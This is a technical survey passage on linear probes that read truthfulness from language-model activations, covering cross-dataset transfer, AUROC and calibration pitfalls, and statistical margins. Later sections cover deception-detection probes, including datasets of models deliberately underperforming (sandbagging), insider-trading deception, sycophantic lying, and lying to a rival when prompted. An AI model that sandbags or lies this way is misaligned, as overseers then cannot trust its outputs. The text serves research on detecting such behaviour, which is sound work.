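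In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA using Llama-2-7B-chat. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63% accuracy.

They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which belong to three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing a story or sentence. Their probes read the outputs of selected attention heads instead of a whole layer. The table shows accuracy for a logistic probe and a difference-of-averages probe:

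| Training data | Logistic | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of task only | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Also other datasets for the same kind of task | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also the test dataset's own training examples | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose as they trained probes on more kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. They take this as evidence that a single boundary separates true from false across tasks.

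In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a prepared statement is true. They used seven datasets and mainly studied Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not between these and biology or mathematics.

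Training on the six other datasets together did not close the gap. Neither did a more elaborate probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them. Azizian and colleagues also used labels from the target dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions. Even this sum did worse than a probe trained directly on the target dataset.

They also tested methods for setting a cut-off that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. A standard calibration method accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but at least 47% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method accepted an average of 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

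### How different are the directions?

The word "orthogonal" in Azizian and colleagues' title refers to the cosine between two probes' weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets and above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. But a cosine somewhat below 0.5 is far from orthogonal here, because the activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value.

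The cosine between two probes is also a poor measure of whether they agree. Suppose activations have two numbers, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but their scores have a correlation of 0.999 because the second number barely affects them.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it explained 98%. The second figure is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe must also perform well.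 The comparison still shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate truth signals. In Azizian and colleagues' own data, the cosine explained only 35% of the variation in lost AUROC.

The same study found good transfer among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. In-domain AUROCs were above 0.95. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true and false claims for every set except ethics, so a shared style might explain some of the transfer. It can't easily explain the transfer to and from the ethical statements, which came from an older dataset.

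Small models give an even clearer case of probes that transfer despite a low cosine. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference-of-averages direction from 50 questions in ARC, a science test. They then used this direction to choose among the answers to other multiple-choice questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer that the model finds most probable:

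| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (same source) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology exam | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history exam | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry exam | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points, and the biology direction brought no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues note that they had only 10 to 30 questions per exam subject, some of them borderline. A direction estimated from so few examples is mostly noise, so it would have a low cosine with any other direction. For biology, at least, a poor estimate explains the low cosine as well as their interpretation does, which is that models represent several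 kinds of correctness separately.

### Adding steps to the same facts

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Six of their tasks use cities and countries. In three of these, the statements are single facts, negated facts, or two facts joined by "and", depending on the task. In the other three, each statement gives the number of cities in a list that are in a certain country. The lists have two, five or six cities, and statements with the longest list give counts for two countries. Three more tasks use equations with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. False equations are off by at most 10.

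In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes transferred across the three simple tasks and the two-city lists, but not beyond them. A probe trained on two-city lists did little better than chance on five-city lists. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation did much worse on two, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

Two-city lists probably belong with the simple facts because the model can use the shortcut described earlier instead of counting. Truth becomes readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts and two-city lists, but only in later layers for longer lists and arithmetic. This supports the shortcut explanation, since truth would probably become readable later if the model were counting the two cities.

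These results suggest that a shared subject is a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer. Five-city lists have the same subject and nearly the same wording as two-city lists, but the probe failed on them. A probe trained on one-operation equations, however, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple city tasks. Transfer seems to depend on whether the model works out the answers in a similar way. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that statement length could also explain the results, because the harder statements are longer. They found the same boundary in all four of their models, but none had more than 9 billion parameters.

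### Why the results differ

The table lists the results with a clear held-out unit. In-domain scores come from probes that were also trained on examples of the held-out kind. Scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Held out | Language model | Score | In-domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic of six (Azaria and Mitchell) | OPT-6.7B | 0.71 | not reported |
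| One topic of six (Azaria and Mitchell) | Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | not reported |
| One topic, with plausible false statements (Servedio and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | not reported |
| One quiz website of 14 (Servedio and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | not reported |
| Eight datasets, after training on TruthfulQA (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| The same eight, after training on 41 others (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.69 | 0.79 |
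| TruthfulQA, after training on ARC (Armstrong and colleagues) | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | about 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Five-city lists, after training on two-city lists (Poulis and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 0.57 (AUROC) | 0.82 (AUROC) |

The language model accounts for some of the differences. With the same statements and the same kind of probe, Llama-2-7B scored 12 points higher than OPT-6.7B, which is almost the same size. Liu and colleagues' difference-of-averages probe reached 0.70 on Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.74 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.77 on Mistral-7B, a smaller but better model than the 13B. These results fit Bao and colleagues' view that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily make the probe more useful. Asking the 13B model directly whether an answer was correct scored 0.73, compared with 0.74 for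 the probe.

The variety of the training data may explain most of the conflict between Liu and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues. Suppose that in each dataset, the average true activation minus the average false one is

*g* + *d*

where *g* is a general truth direction and *d* is specific to the dataset. Suppose also that every *d* is three times as long as *g*, and that they are all at right angles to *g* and to each other. Two probes trained on different datasets then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. They look unrelated even though both contain *g*.

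A difference-of-averages probe trained equally on *k* datasets points along *g* plus the average of *k* specific directions. The specific parts partly cancel, and the probe's cosine with *g* is

1/√(1 + 9/*k*)

This value is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.63 for six and 0.91 for 41. A probe trained on six datasets therefore still has a large dataset-specific part, which is small by 41. More examples from the same datasets would not shrink that part, because it is not sampling error. Liu and colleagues found this pattern.

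The same model accounts for Azizian and colleagues' weighted sums. The best direction for a new dataset includes that dataset's own *d*, which no combination of the other probes contains. Their result therefore shows that a task's own probe has an advantage, but it doesn't rule out a general direction. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. Real datasets won't be this simple, and the two studies differ in whether the language model wrote the answers being judged.

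The specific part *d* may be unrelated to truth. It can be a shortcut in the dataset, which raises the in-domain score and makes the drop on other datasets look like a failure to transfer what the probe learned about truth. TruthfulQA is the clearest candidate. Namjoo and colleagues could predict its labels from six features of the wording, and probes trained on it do very well on it and badly on other datasets. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a direction learned from TruthfulQA improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 45 points in the three small models, compared with 5 to 13 for the ARC direction. Wording probably explains some of that difference.

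Liu and colleagues' logistic probe was 90% accurate on XSum, a set of news summaries, when trained on XSum examples, and 64% accurate when trained only on other kinds of task. Adding a second set of news summaries to the training data lowered accuracy on XSum, although it should have helped. The difference-of-averages probe fell from 76% to 68%, and a version of the whole language model fine-tuned to judge truth fell from 79% to 58%. The probe and the model seem to have learned something from the second set that was misleading on XSum.

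Shortcuts shared by the training and test datasets can also make transfer look better than it is. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write false answers for many of their text-generation datasets, so a probe that recognised GPT-4-turbo's style could do well on an unseen task of the same kind without detecting falsehood. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-of-averages probe also scored 0.73 and 0.71 on two sentence-completion datasets that come with their own wrong endings. A text-only classifier trained on the same 41 datasets and tested on the same eight would show how much of the 0.70 average a probe could get from wording alone.

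## What AUROC and other scores show and hide

Some of the results on held-out topics are accuracies and others are AUROCs. The two can differ widely for the same probe on the same statements, because accuracy depends on a cut-off between "true" and "false" and AUROC does not.

### When the cut-off fails but the ranking survives

Suppose a probe gives these scores to statements on two topics:

| | True statements | False statements |
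|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Topic B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 |

Within each topic, every true statement scores above every false one, so each topic's AUROC is 1.0. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels everything in topic A true and everything in topic B false, so its accuracy is 50%.

Pooling the topics gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a true and a false statement. The two true statements from topic A outrank all four false ones, but the two from topic B outrank only the false ones from their own topic. So 12 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, an AUROC of 0.75. No single cut-off classifies more than six of the eight statements correctly, but separate cut-offs of 0.75 for topic A and 0.25 for topic B would classify all eight correctly.

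A linear probe can easily behave this way if the average activation on a new topic differs from the average in training. The total *w*·*h* + *b* then shifts by the same amount for every statement on that topic. This changes which statements cross the cut-off but not their order.

Azaria and Mitchell had this problem with the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, most of which their probes classified as true. They used 30% of the sentences, about 74, to find a better cut-off and tested it on the rest. The new cut-offs averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer. Accuracy rose at all five layers, from 0.56–0.64 to 0.65–0.71.

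This is fair because the sentences used to set the cut-off were not in the test. But the higher figures depend on having labelled examples of the new kind of text, so a paper should also report the lower figures, obtained without them. A researcher with no labels could put the cut-off at the median score, but this works only if about half the statements are true, and in ordinary use nobody knows that share.

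A better cut-off can also make a probe look more useful than it is. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. In seven of its twelve tests, the correct label was "ready" in only 13% to 29% of cases, and accuracy with the old cut-off averaged 23 percentage points below accuracy with the best possible one. Using eight labelled videos to choose a new cut-off recovered 93% of that loss. However, even the best possible cut-off beat a rule that always answers "not ready" by less than three points. The probe's ranking did contain information, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.76, but accuracy barely reflected it.

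### Pooled and within-topic AUROC

Pooling can also make a probe look much better than it is. Suppose a probe gives every statement in a topic the same score. One topic has 90 true statements and 10 false ones and gets the higher score. The other has 10 true and 90 false. Together they give 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs:

| Pair | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True from the first topic, false from the second | 8,100 | Correct |
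| Both from the same topic | 1,800 | Tie |
| True from the second topic, false from the first | 100 | Wrong |

The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90, but the AUROC within each topic is 0.5. This probe detects only the topic, yet it has a higher pooled AUROC than the probe in the first example, which ranked the statements in each topic perfectly. Researchers need to report AUROC within groups as well, because a shortcut can raise the pooled score.

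Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that covers both examples:

pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between groups)

Here λ is the share of true-false pairs in which both members come from the same group. In the first example, λ is 0.5, the AUROC within topics is 1 and the AUROC between them is 0.5. In the second, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within groups is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 0.988.

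With many small groups, λ is close to zero and the pooled score barely reflects ranking within a group. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared language models' confidence in their reasoning with whether their answers were right. One confidence score had an AUROC of 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

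Bulut found an even larger gap for probes that predict, early in an attempt, whether a language model will solve a mathematics problem, using 128 problems with 256 attempts at each. A probe on activations from the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 on a pooled sample of eight attempts per problem. On the 22 problems with enough failures and successes to compare, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496. The probe had mostly learned to tell hard problems from easy ones. Scoring each attempt without activations, by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, gave an AUROC of 0.981 on the pooled sample.

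A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weaker signal within problems, so Bulut also trained a probe on activations with each problem's average subtracted. This second probe's AUROC within problems was 0.490 after four tokens and never rose above 0.556.

Some existing hallucination detectors also act like the probe that gives a whole group one score, because they compute a single score per question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that their AUROC within a question is always 50%, however well they do on the pooled answers.

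The effect of pooling is often smaller. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained a hallucination probe on the activations of a separate model that reads the finished answer. On RAGTruth, the probe's AUROC was 0.894 when answers from six models were pooled and averaged 0.857 when each model's answers were scored separately. The six models hallucinated in 9.3% to 55.8% of their answers, so recognising which model wrote an answer helps on the pooled data. Answer length mattered less, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the AUROC only to 0.881.

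Pooling predictions across cross-validation folds can also distort AUROC. When each topic is held out in turn, a different probe scores each topic, and the probes may use different scales. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the best detector on long answers had an average AUROC of 0.731 over five folds. Pooling the same predictions lowered it to 0.688, below another detector's 0.728. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and uses the plain average over its test sets as the main score.

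An average over groups also depends on how the groups are weighted. Bulut's 0.496 comes from weighting each problem by its number of failures, and weighting by the number of pairs gives 0.515. Listing the AUROC for every topic avoids having to choose weights, if each topic has enough true and false statements.

Scoring within topics removes only cues that are constant within a topic. The name of a common country and the product *y*·*p* both vary between statements, so either can still produce a high AUROC within every topic.

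### Scores well below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 on a single topic usually means the probe has learned a feature whose relation to truth is reversed on that topic, as in the near-zero AUROCs that Poulis and colleagues found on negated statements. Reversing the sign of the probe's scores changes an AUROC of *a* to 1 − *a*.

A low pooled AUROC is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when the probe's ranking isn't inverted within any topic. In the example with 90% and 10% true statements, suppose a probe ranks each topic perfectly but scores every statement in the mostly false topic above every statement in the other. It ranks all 1,800 pairs within topics correctly but only 100 of the pairs between topics, so its pooled AUROC is 0.19.

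*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows why a very low score is not enough to conclude that the language model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In its main experiment, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with rivals. With allies, the secret value and the expected answer are always the same, so the training labels could not determine which of the two the probe would learn.

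A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test activations, so the secret value could still be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including some with rivals, so the improvement doesn't come only from separating the two labels. It may also have detected a copy of the value stated in the prompt, which is much simpler than detecting whether a claim is true.

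The reversal sometimes comes from how researchers define the labels. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements break the user's expectation and count as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth.

A researcher who gets an AUROC of 0.27 may want to reverse the detector's scores and report 0.73 instead. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list 0.27 on TruthfulQA for a detector based on how much activations vary between sampled answers, and give the flipped figure in a note. The same detector scored 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench without flipping. Anyone using it on new text would need labels to know whether to flip its scores.

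Flipping the sign after looking at the test labels also keeps the AUROC from ever falling below 0.5, so even random scores look slightly informative. With 25 true and 25 false statements, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the better of *a* and 1 − *a* averages about 0.57. The sign, like a cut-off, has to come from the training data or from labelled statements on the new topic that are kept out of the test.

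### What a working detector needs

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged. But a cut-off of 0.5 would then label every statement false. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a detector's cut-off or probabilities are good.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives an example with language models as judges, whose verdicts are accepted only if their confidence is at least 0.5. Rescaling the confidence scores with an increasing curve fitted on other domains left their ranking unchanged, but it reduced the share of accepted verdicts from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss of the resulting decisions from 0.507 to 0.728.

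Cut-offs can fail even more badly on a new task. Sadhu and colleagues applied Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to flag unsafe content, to cases that might break a written regulation. Its AUROC was 0.908, but its F1 at its own cut-off was only 0.158. Resetting the cut-off with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 to 0.804.

Calibration matters when people use the scores as probabilities. A probe is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it scores near 0.8 are true, and likewise for other values. One common way to measure calibration is to group statements into bands by score, then average the gap between each band's mean score and the share of its statements that are true. For the probes that Rathmayr and colleagues tested, this average gap was 0.07 to 0.09 on all of RAGTruth but reached 0.12 on individual tasks.

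A detector that interrupts users must also have few false alarms. For a detector that flags false statements, the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements it flags, and the detection rate is the share of false statements it flags. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different detection rates at a low false-alarm rate:

| Detector | How it ranks statements | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
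|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% of false statements look more suspicious than any true one, and the other 10% are mixed in at random with the true ones | 0.95 | About 90% |
| Second | 5% of true statements look more suspicious than any false one, and the other 95% look less suspicious than any false one | 0.95 | 0% |

The second detector cannot flag a single false statement without first flagging 5% of the true ones.

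AUROC and the detection rate at 1% false alarms can move in opposite directions. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or many more. On text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the larger training set raised the average AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 0.031.

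Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate takes many true statements, because with only 50, one false alarm is a rate of 2%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate next to AUROC, but leaves it out for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples. Even 100 is very few, because the result then depends on one or two statements.

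AUROC also does not account for how common false statements are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false statements and 5% of true ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 false statements and 25 true ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. If only 10 statements in 1,000 are false, it flags 9 false statements and about 50 true ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct.

In tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, the best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on all of RAGTruth, but about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated in only about one answer in ten. Its AUROC on these answers was still above 0.81.

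### The share of in-domain accuracy recovered

Recovered accuracy is the share of in-domain accuracy that a probe keeps on a new dataset. It can be high even for a probe that guesses, and it is only as reliable as the in-domain accuracy used as its denominator.

Suppose a truth signal gives 75% accuracy on every dataset, and one dataset also has a strong wording cue. A probe trained on that dataset uses the cue and reaches 95%. A probe trained on another dataset reads only the truth signal and gets 75% on the first, so it "recovers" 79% of the first probe's accuracy. About a fifth appears to be lost, although all of the truth signal transferred. If the other dataset has the same cue, its probe may also reach 95%, and the recovered share is then 100%, even though transfer is least informative in this case.

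Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects for guessing, but it makes the recovered share more sensitive to an inflated ceiling. In the first case, the share falls from 79% to 25/45, or 56%.

The ceiling can also be too high because a random split leaked entities, or because someone picked the best of many probes on the test data. Measuring the ceiling on a grouped split avoids the leak. The two accuracies are more useful than their ratio, especially when reported next to the score of a text-only classifier on the same dataset.

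### Statements about one entity are not independent

Every score is an estimate, and the usual margins of error assume that each test statement is a separate piece of evidence. But if a language model knows little about a scientist, a probe may fail on many of the statements about that scientist. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of statements per entity, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's results (right or wrong) on two statements about the same entity. Dividing the total number of statements by the design effect gives the number of independent statements that would provide the same precision.

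A test with 1,500 statements about 50 entities, 30 for each, and ρ = 0.1 has a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so it is about as precise as a test with 385 independent statements. For a probe with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about four percentage points, instead of the two that 1,500 independent statements would give. Adding more statements about the same entities doesn't help much, because 50 entities with ρ = 0.1 can never give more precision than 50/0.1 = 500 independent statements.

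The correlation can also be negative, which makes the usual margin of error too wide. This happens, for example, when a probe gives the same label to the true and the false statement about a city, because it then gets exactly one of them right. The formula also assumes groups of equal size. It applies to averages such as accuracy, but only roughly to AUROC.

Resampling by group, also called a cluster bootstrap, works for any score and doesn't require an estimate of ρ:

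1. Draw entities at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Take all the statements about each entity drawn, and take them twice if the entity came up twice.
3. Compute the score on these statements.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two probes, a researcher scores both on each resample of the data and reports the range of the difference between their scores. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) does this for the gap between two kinds of hallucination, resampling whole prompts 2,000 times.

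Bulut drew whole problems when testing whether signals from the start of an attempt improve on a question-only baseline. On 17 test problems, the AUROC rose by 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167, which is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

Statements about cities can share a country as well as a city, but resampling by city accounts only for shared cities. A cautious researcher can resample by city and by country separately and report the wider confidence interval.

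AUROC estimates are also less precise when few examples have the rarer label. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on 200 questions per model, but the two models answered only 12 and 5 of them correctly. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, too wide to establish which detector was best.

### How little six topics establish

For a claim about new topics, the number of topics matters more than the number of statements. Azaria and Mitchell's probes on Llama-2-7B had an average accuracy of 0.83 over six held-out topics. If all 6,084 statements were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But the six accuracies range from 0.69 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.084. Treating the topics as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.92 for the average.

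By the same method, the range for accuracy on a seventh topic is wider still, from 0.60 to 1. For OPT-6.7B, whose average is 0.71, the range is 0.46 to 0.96, which includes chance.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Azaria and Mitchell chose topics with clear facts and convenient tables, which are not a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. The figures also come from the best of five layers. Any two probes share four of their five training topics, so the six results are not independent.

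Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because six topics are too few to show how much topics vary. For an average over six topics, the bootstrap interval is typically about 30% narrower than the interval above, which allows for the small sample.

Six topics are more informative for comparing two language models, because a hard topic tends to lower both scores. Llama-2-7B beat OPT-6.7B on all six, by 5 to 17 points, with an average difference of 12 points (95% interval about 7 to 17). If neither model were better, one of them would win on all six topics about 3% of the time.

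## What success or failure on held-out data means

Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on new statements about cities but only 0.55 on statements about medicine, and the medical test is large enough to rule out bad luck. There are three main explanations:

- The probe learned a shortcut from the city statements that doesn't work on medical ones.
- The language model doesn't represent whether the medical statements are true, at least not in the activations that the probe reads.
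- The model does represent it, but along a direction that the city statements didn't pick out.

More varied training data could help if the probe learned a shortcut or the wrong direction, but no training data will help if the model doesn't represent the truth.

### Two tests that separate the explanations

One test trains a new probe on labelled medical statements and scores it on other medical statements that share no names with the training set. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain something that predicts the labels. The other test scores the original probe on city statements in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label.

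| Explanation | New probe, trained on medicine | Original probe, on cities with the cue balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Succeeds | Fails |
| Model doesn't represent truth in medicine | Fails | Succeeds |
| Truth lies along another direction | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Real results are less clear-cut because a probe can rely partly on a shortcut and partly on truth, and the second test covers only the cues that someone has thought of. The new probe may also rely on a shortcut in the medical statements, so it needs the same controls as the original. If the new probe fails, the model may still represent truth at another layer, or in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

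### A few components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained new probes in this way to detect deception rather than whether a statement is true. They first trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.706 on Report and 0.874 on Confirm, two insider-trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. New probes trained on each of these three datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain information about deception.

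They then looked for a better probe whose weights still came from the role-play labels. They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. Starting with none, a search repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, stopping after 8 to 15 components on average. On target examples held out from the search, the AUROC was 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to that of probes trained on those datasets.

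The role-play data could therefore produce a probe that transfers, but ordinary training put the weight on other components. Keeping only the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than using the full activations.

The search used target labels, which makes its result less surprising. Role-play training gives each component a positive or negative weight. Even if those signs were unrelated to the target task, about half would be right by chance, and the search could keep those components and drop the rest. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

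A selection that used no target labels provides better evidence. A language model compared the highest- and lowest-scoring role-play examples for each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it was likely to generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on Report but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, respectively 78% and 25% of the improvement from the search. The descriptions suggest that the original probe relied heavily on surface features of the role-play scenarios, although nobody has tested this by removing those features.

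### When a new probe also fails

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question-and-answer benchmarks in ways meant to keep the facts recoverable. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, reversed the clause order, or translated them into French and Spanish. For each alteration, they trained a new probe on altered statements and tested it on others altered in the same way.

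This design tests the model's representation rather than the probe's transfer. The new probe isn't trained on clean text, so a shortcut learned from clean text can't explain a low score. A difference in truth direction between clean and altered text can't explain it either, because the new probe can learn the direction for altered text.

Haller and colleagues tested ten language models and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each kind of altered text was. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's clean statements was at least 0.96, and it fell as perplexity rose. Most other models and datasets showed the same trend. The AUROC fell about as steeply on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the drop. They conclude that models represent truth in a way that depends on superficial resemblance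 to their training text.

Damage to the statements could also lower the scores. "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" becomes false if a typo changes the last letter, and some versions had five typos. False statements rarely become true this way. Suppose a share *δ* of the true statements become false but keep the label "true", and the probe scores them like other false statements. An AUROC of *a* then falls to

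(1 − *δ*)·*a* + *δ*/2

A fall from 0.96 to 0.80 would require about 35% of the true statements to become false. Five typos in a short sentence could conceivably cause that, but it would be a high error rate for a translation program.

Adding stray punctuation is a fairer test because it removes no letters. It also lowered the AUROC, so lost information can't explain the whole effect. The translation results are harder to interpret because the AUROC fell even though perplexity hardly rose, which doesn't fit the idea that unfamiliar text is the cause. Mistranslation or weaker model knowledge in French and Spanish could explain the drop.

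The paper doesn't report a check that the altered statements kept their meaning. It also chose each probe's layer on clean text, so a truth signal that moved to another layer would look as if it had disappeared. Asking people to judge whether a sample of the altered statements kept their meaning, and choosing the layer again on altered text, would address both problems.

Negation left the probes' AUROC unchanged. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that Levinstein and Herrmann's failures on negated statements came from the trained probe, not the model. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because a probe trained only on negated statements can learn which names belong together and reverse the sign, even if the model never combines the fact with the negation. Only training on affirmative and negated statements together would rule this out.

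The comparison between models is also doubtful. The paper measures brittleness by the slope of AUROC against perplexity. Llama 3.1 70B appears to be the most brittle model, with a slope of −1.53 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements compared with −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. The paper calls these slopes standardized, but one of its slopes is −5.30, and a standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't be below −1. The slopes are probably per unit of perplexity, in which case a model whose perplexity changes little would get a steep slope even if its AUROC fell only modestly.

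### Can one probe combine several shortcuts?

Ying and colleagues found that probes can fail to transfer to data on which newly trained probes succeed. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five ordinary kinds of truth but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying. Probes trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95 on new examples of such lying.

The sycophantic lies come from asking the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time after a supposed expert had named an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the reply counted as a lie. In the honest examples, the expert named the answer that the model had originally given. The final reply agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement.

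However, a changed answer isn't always a lie. A model that reads an expert's opinion may come to represent the new answer as true, and a truth probe should then score it as true. Ying and colleagues used only questions on which the model had been confident, and got similar results when they kept only those it had originally answered correctly. This makes it less likely that the model was persuaded, but doesn't rule it out.

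A probe's performance on held-out data also depends on how the language model was trained. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, before the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The paper suggests that chat training makes the models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood.

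Probes trained on the inverted statements, where the user asks for dishonesty and truths count as lies, scored well below chance (0.28) when transferred. But one probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

A joint probe can also succeed without any general signal. Suppose each kind of data has its own feature, which is +1 for honest examples, −1 for dishonest ones, and 0 in every other kind of data. A probe that adds up the features for its training kinds classifies every example of those kinds correctly. On a new kind, all the features it adds up are 0, so its AUROC is 0.5. The features could all be shortcuts. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples, but its training data included the two kinds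 of lying on which the other probes had failed, so its success is not evidence that it transfers to a new kind of lie.

The inverted statements also show that the joint probe can't simply detect truth, because it has to score "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie when the user has asked for dishonesty. It might instead detect whether a statement does what the user asked. Most of the ordinary statements come after the request "Please tell me a fact", so true statements do what the user asked in those cases too.

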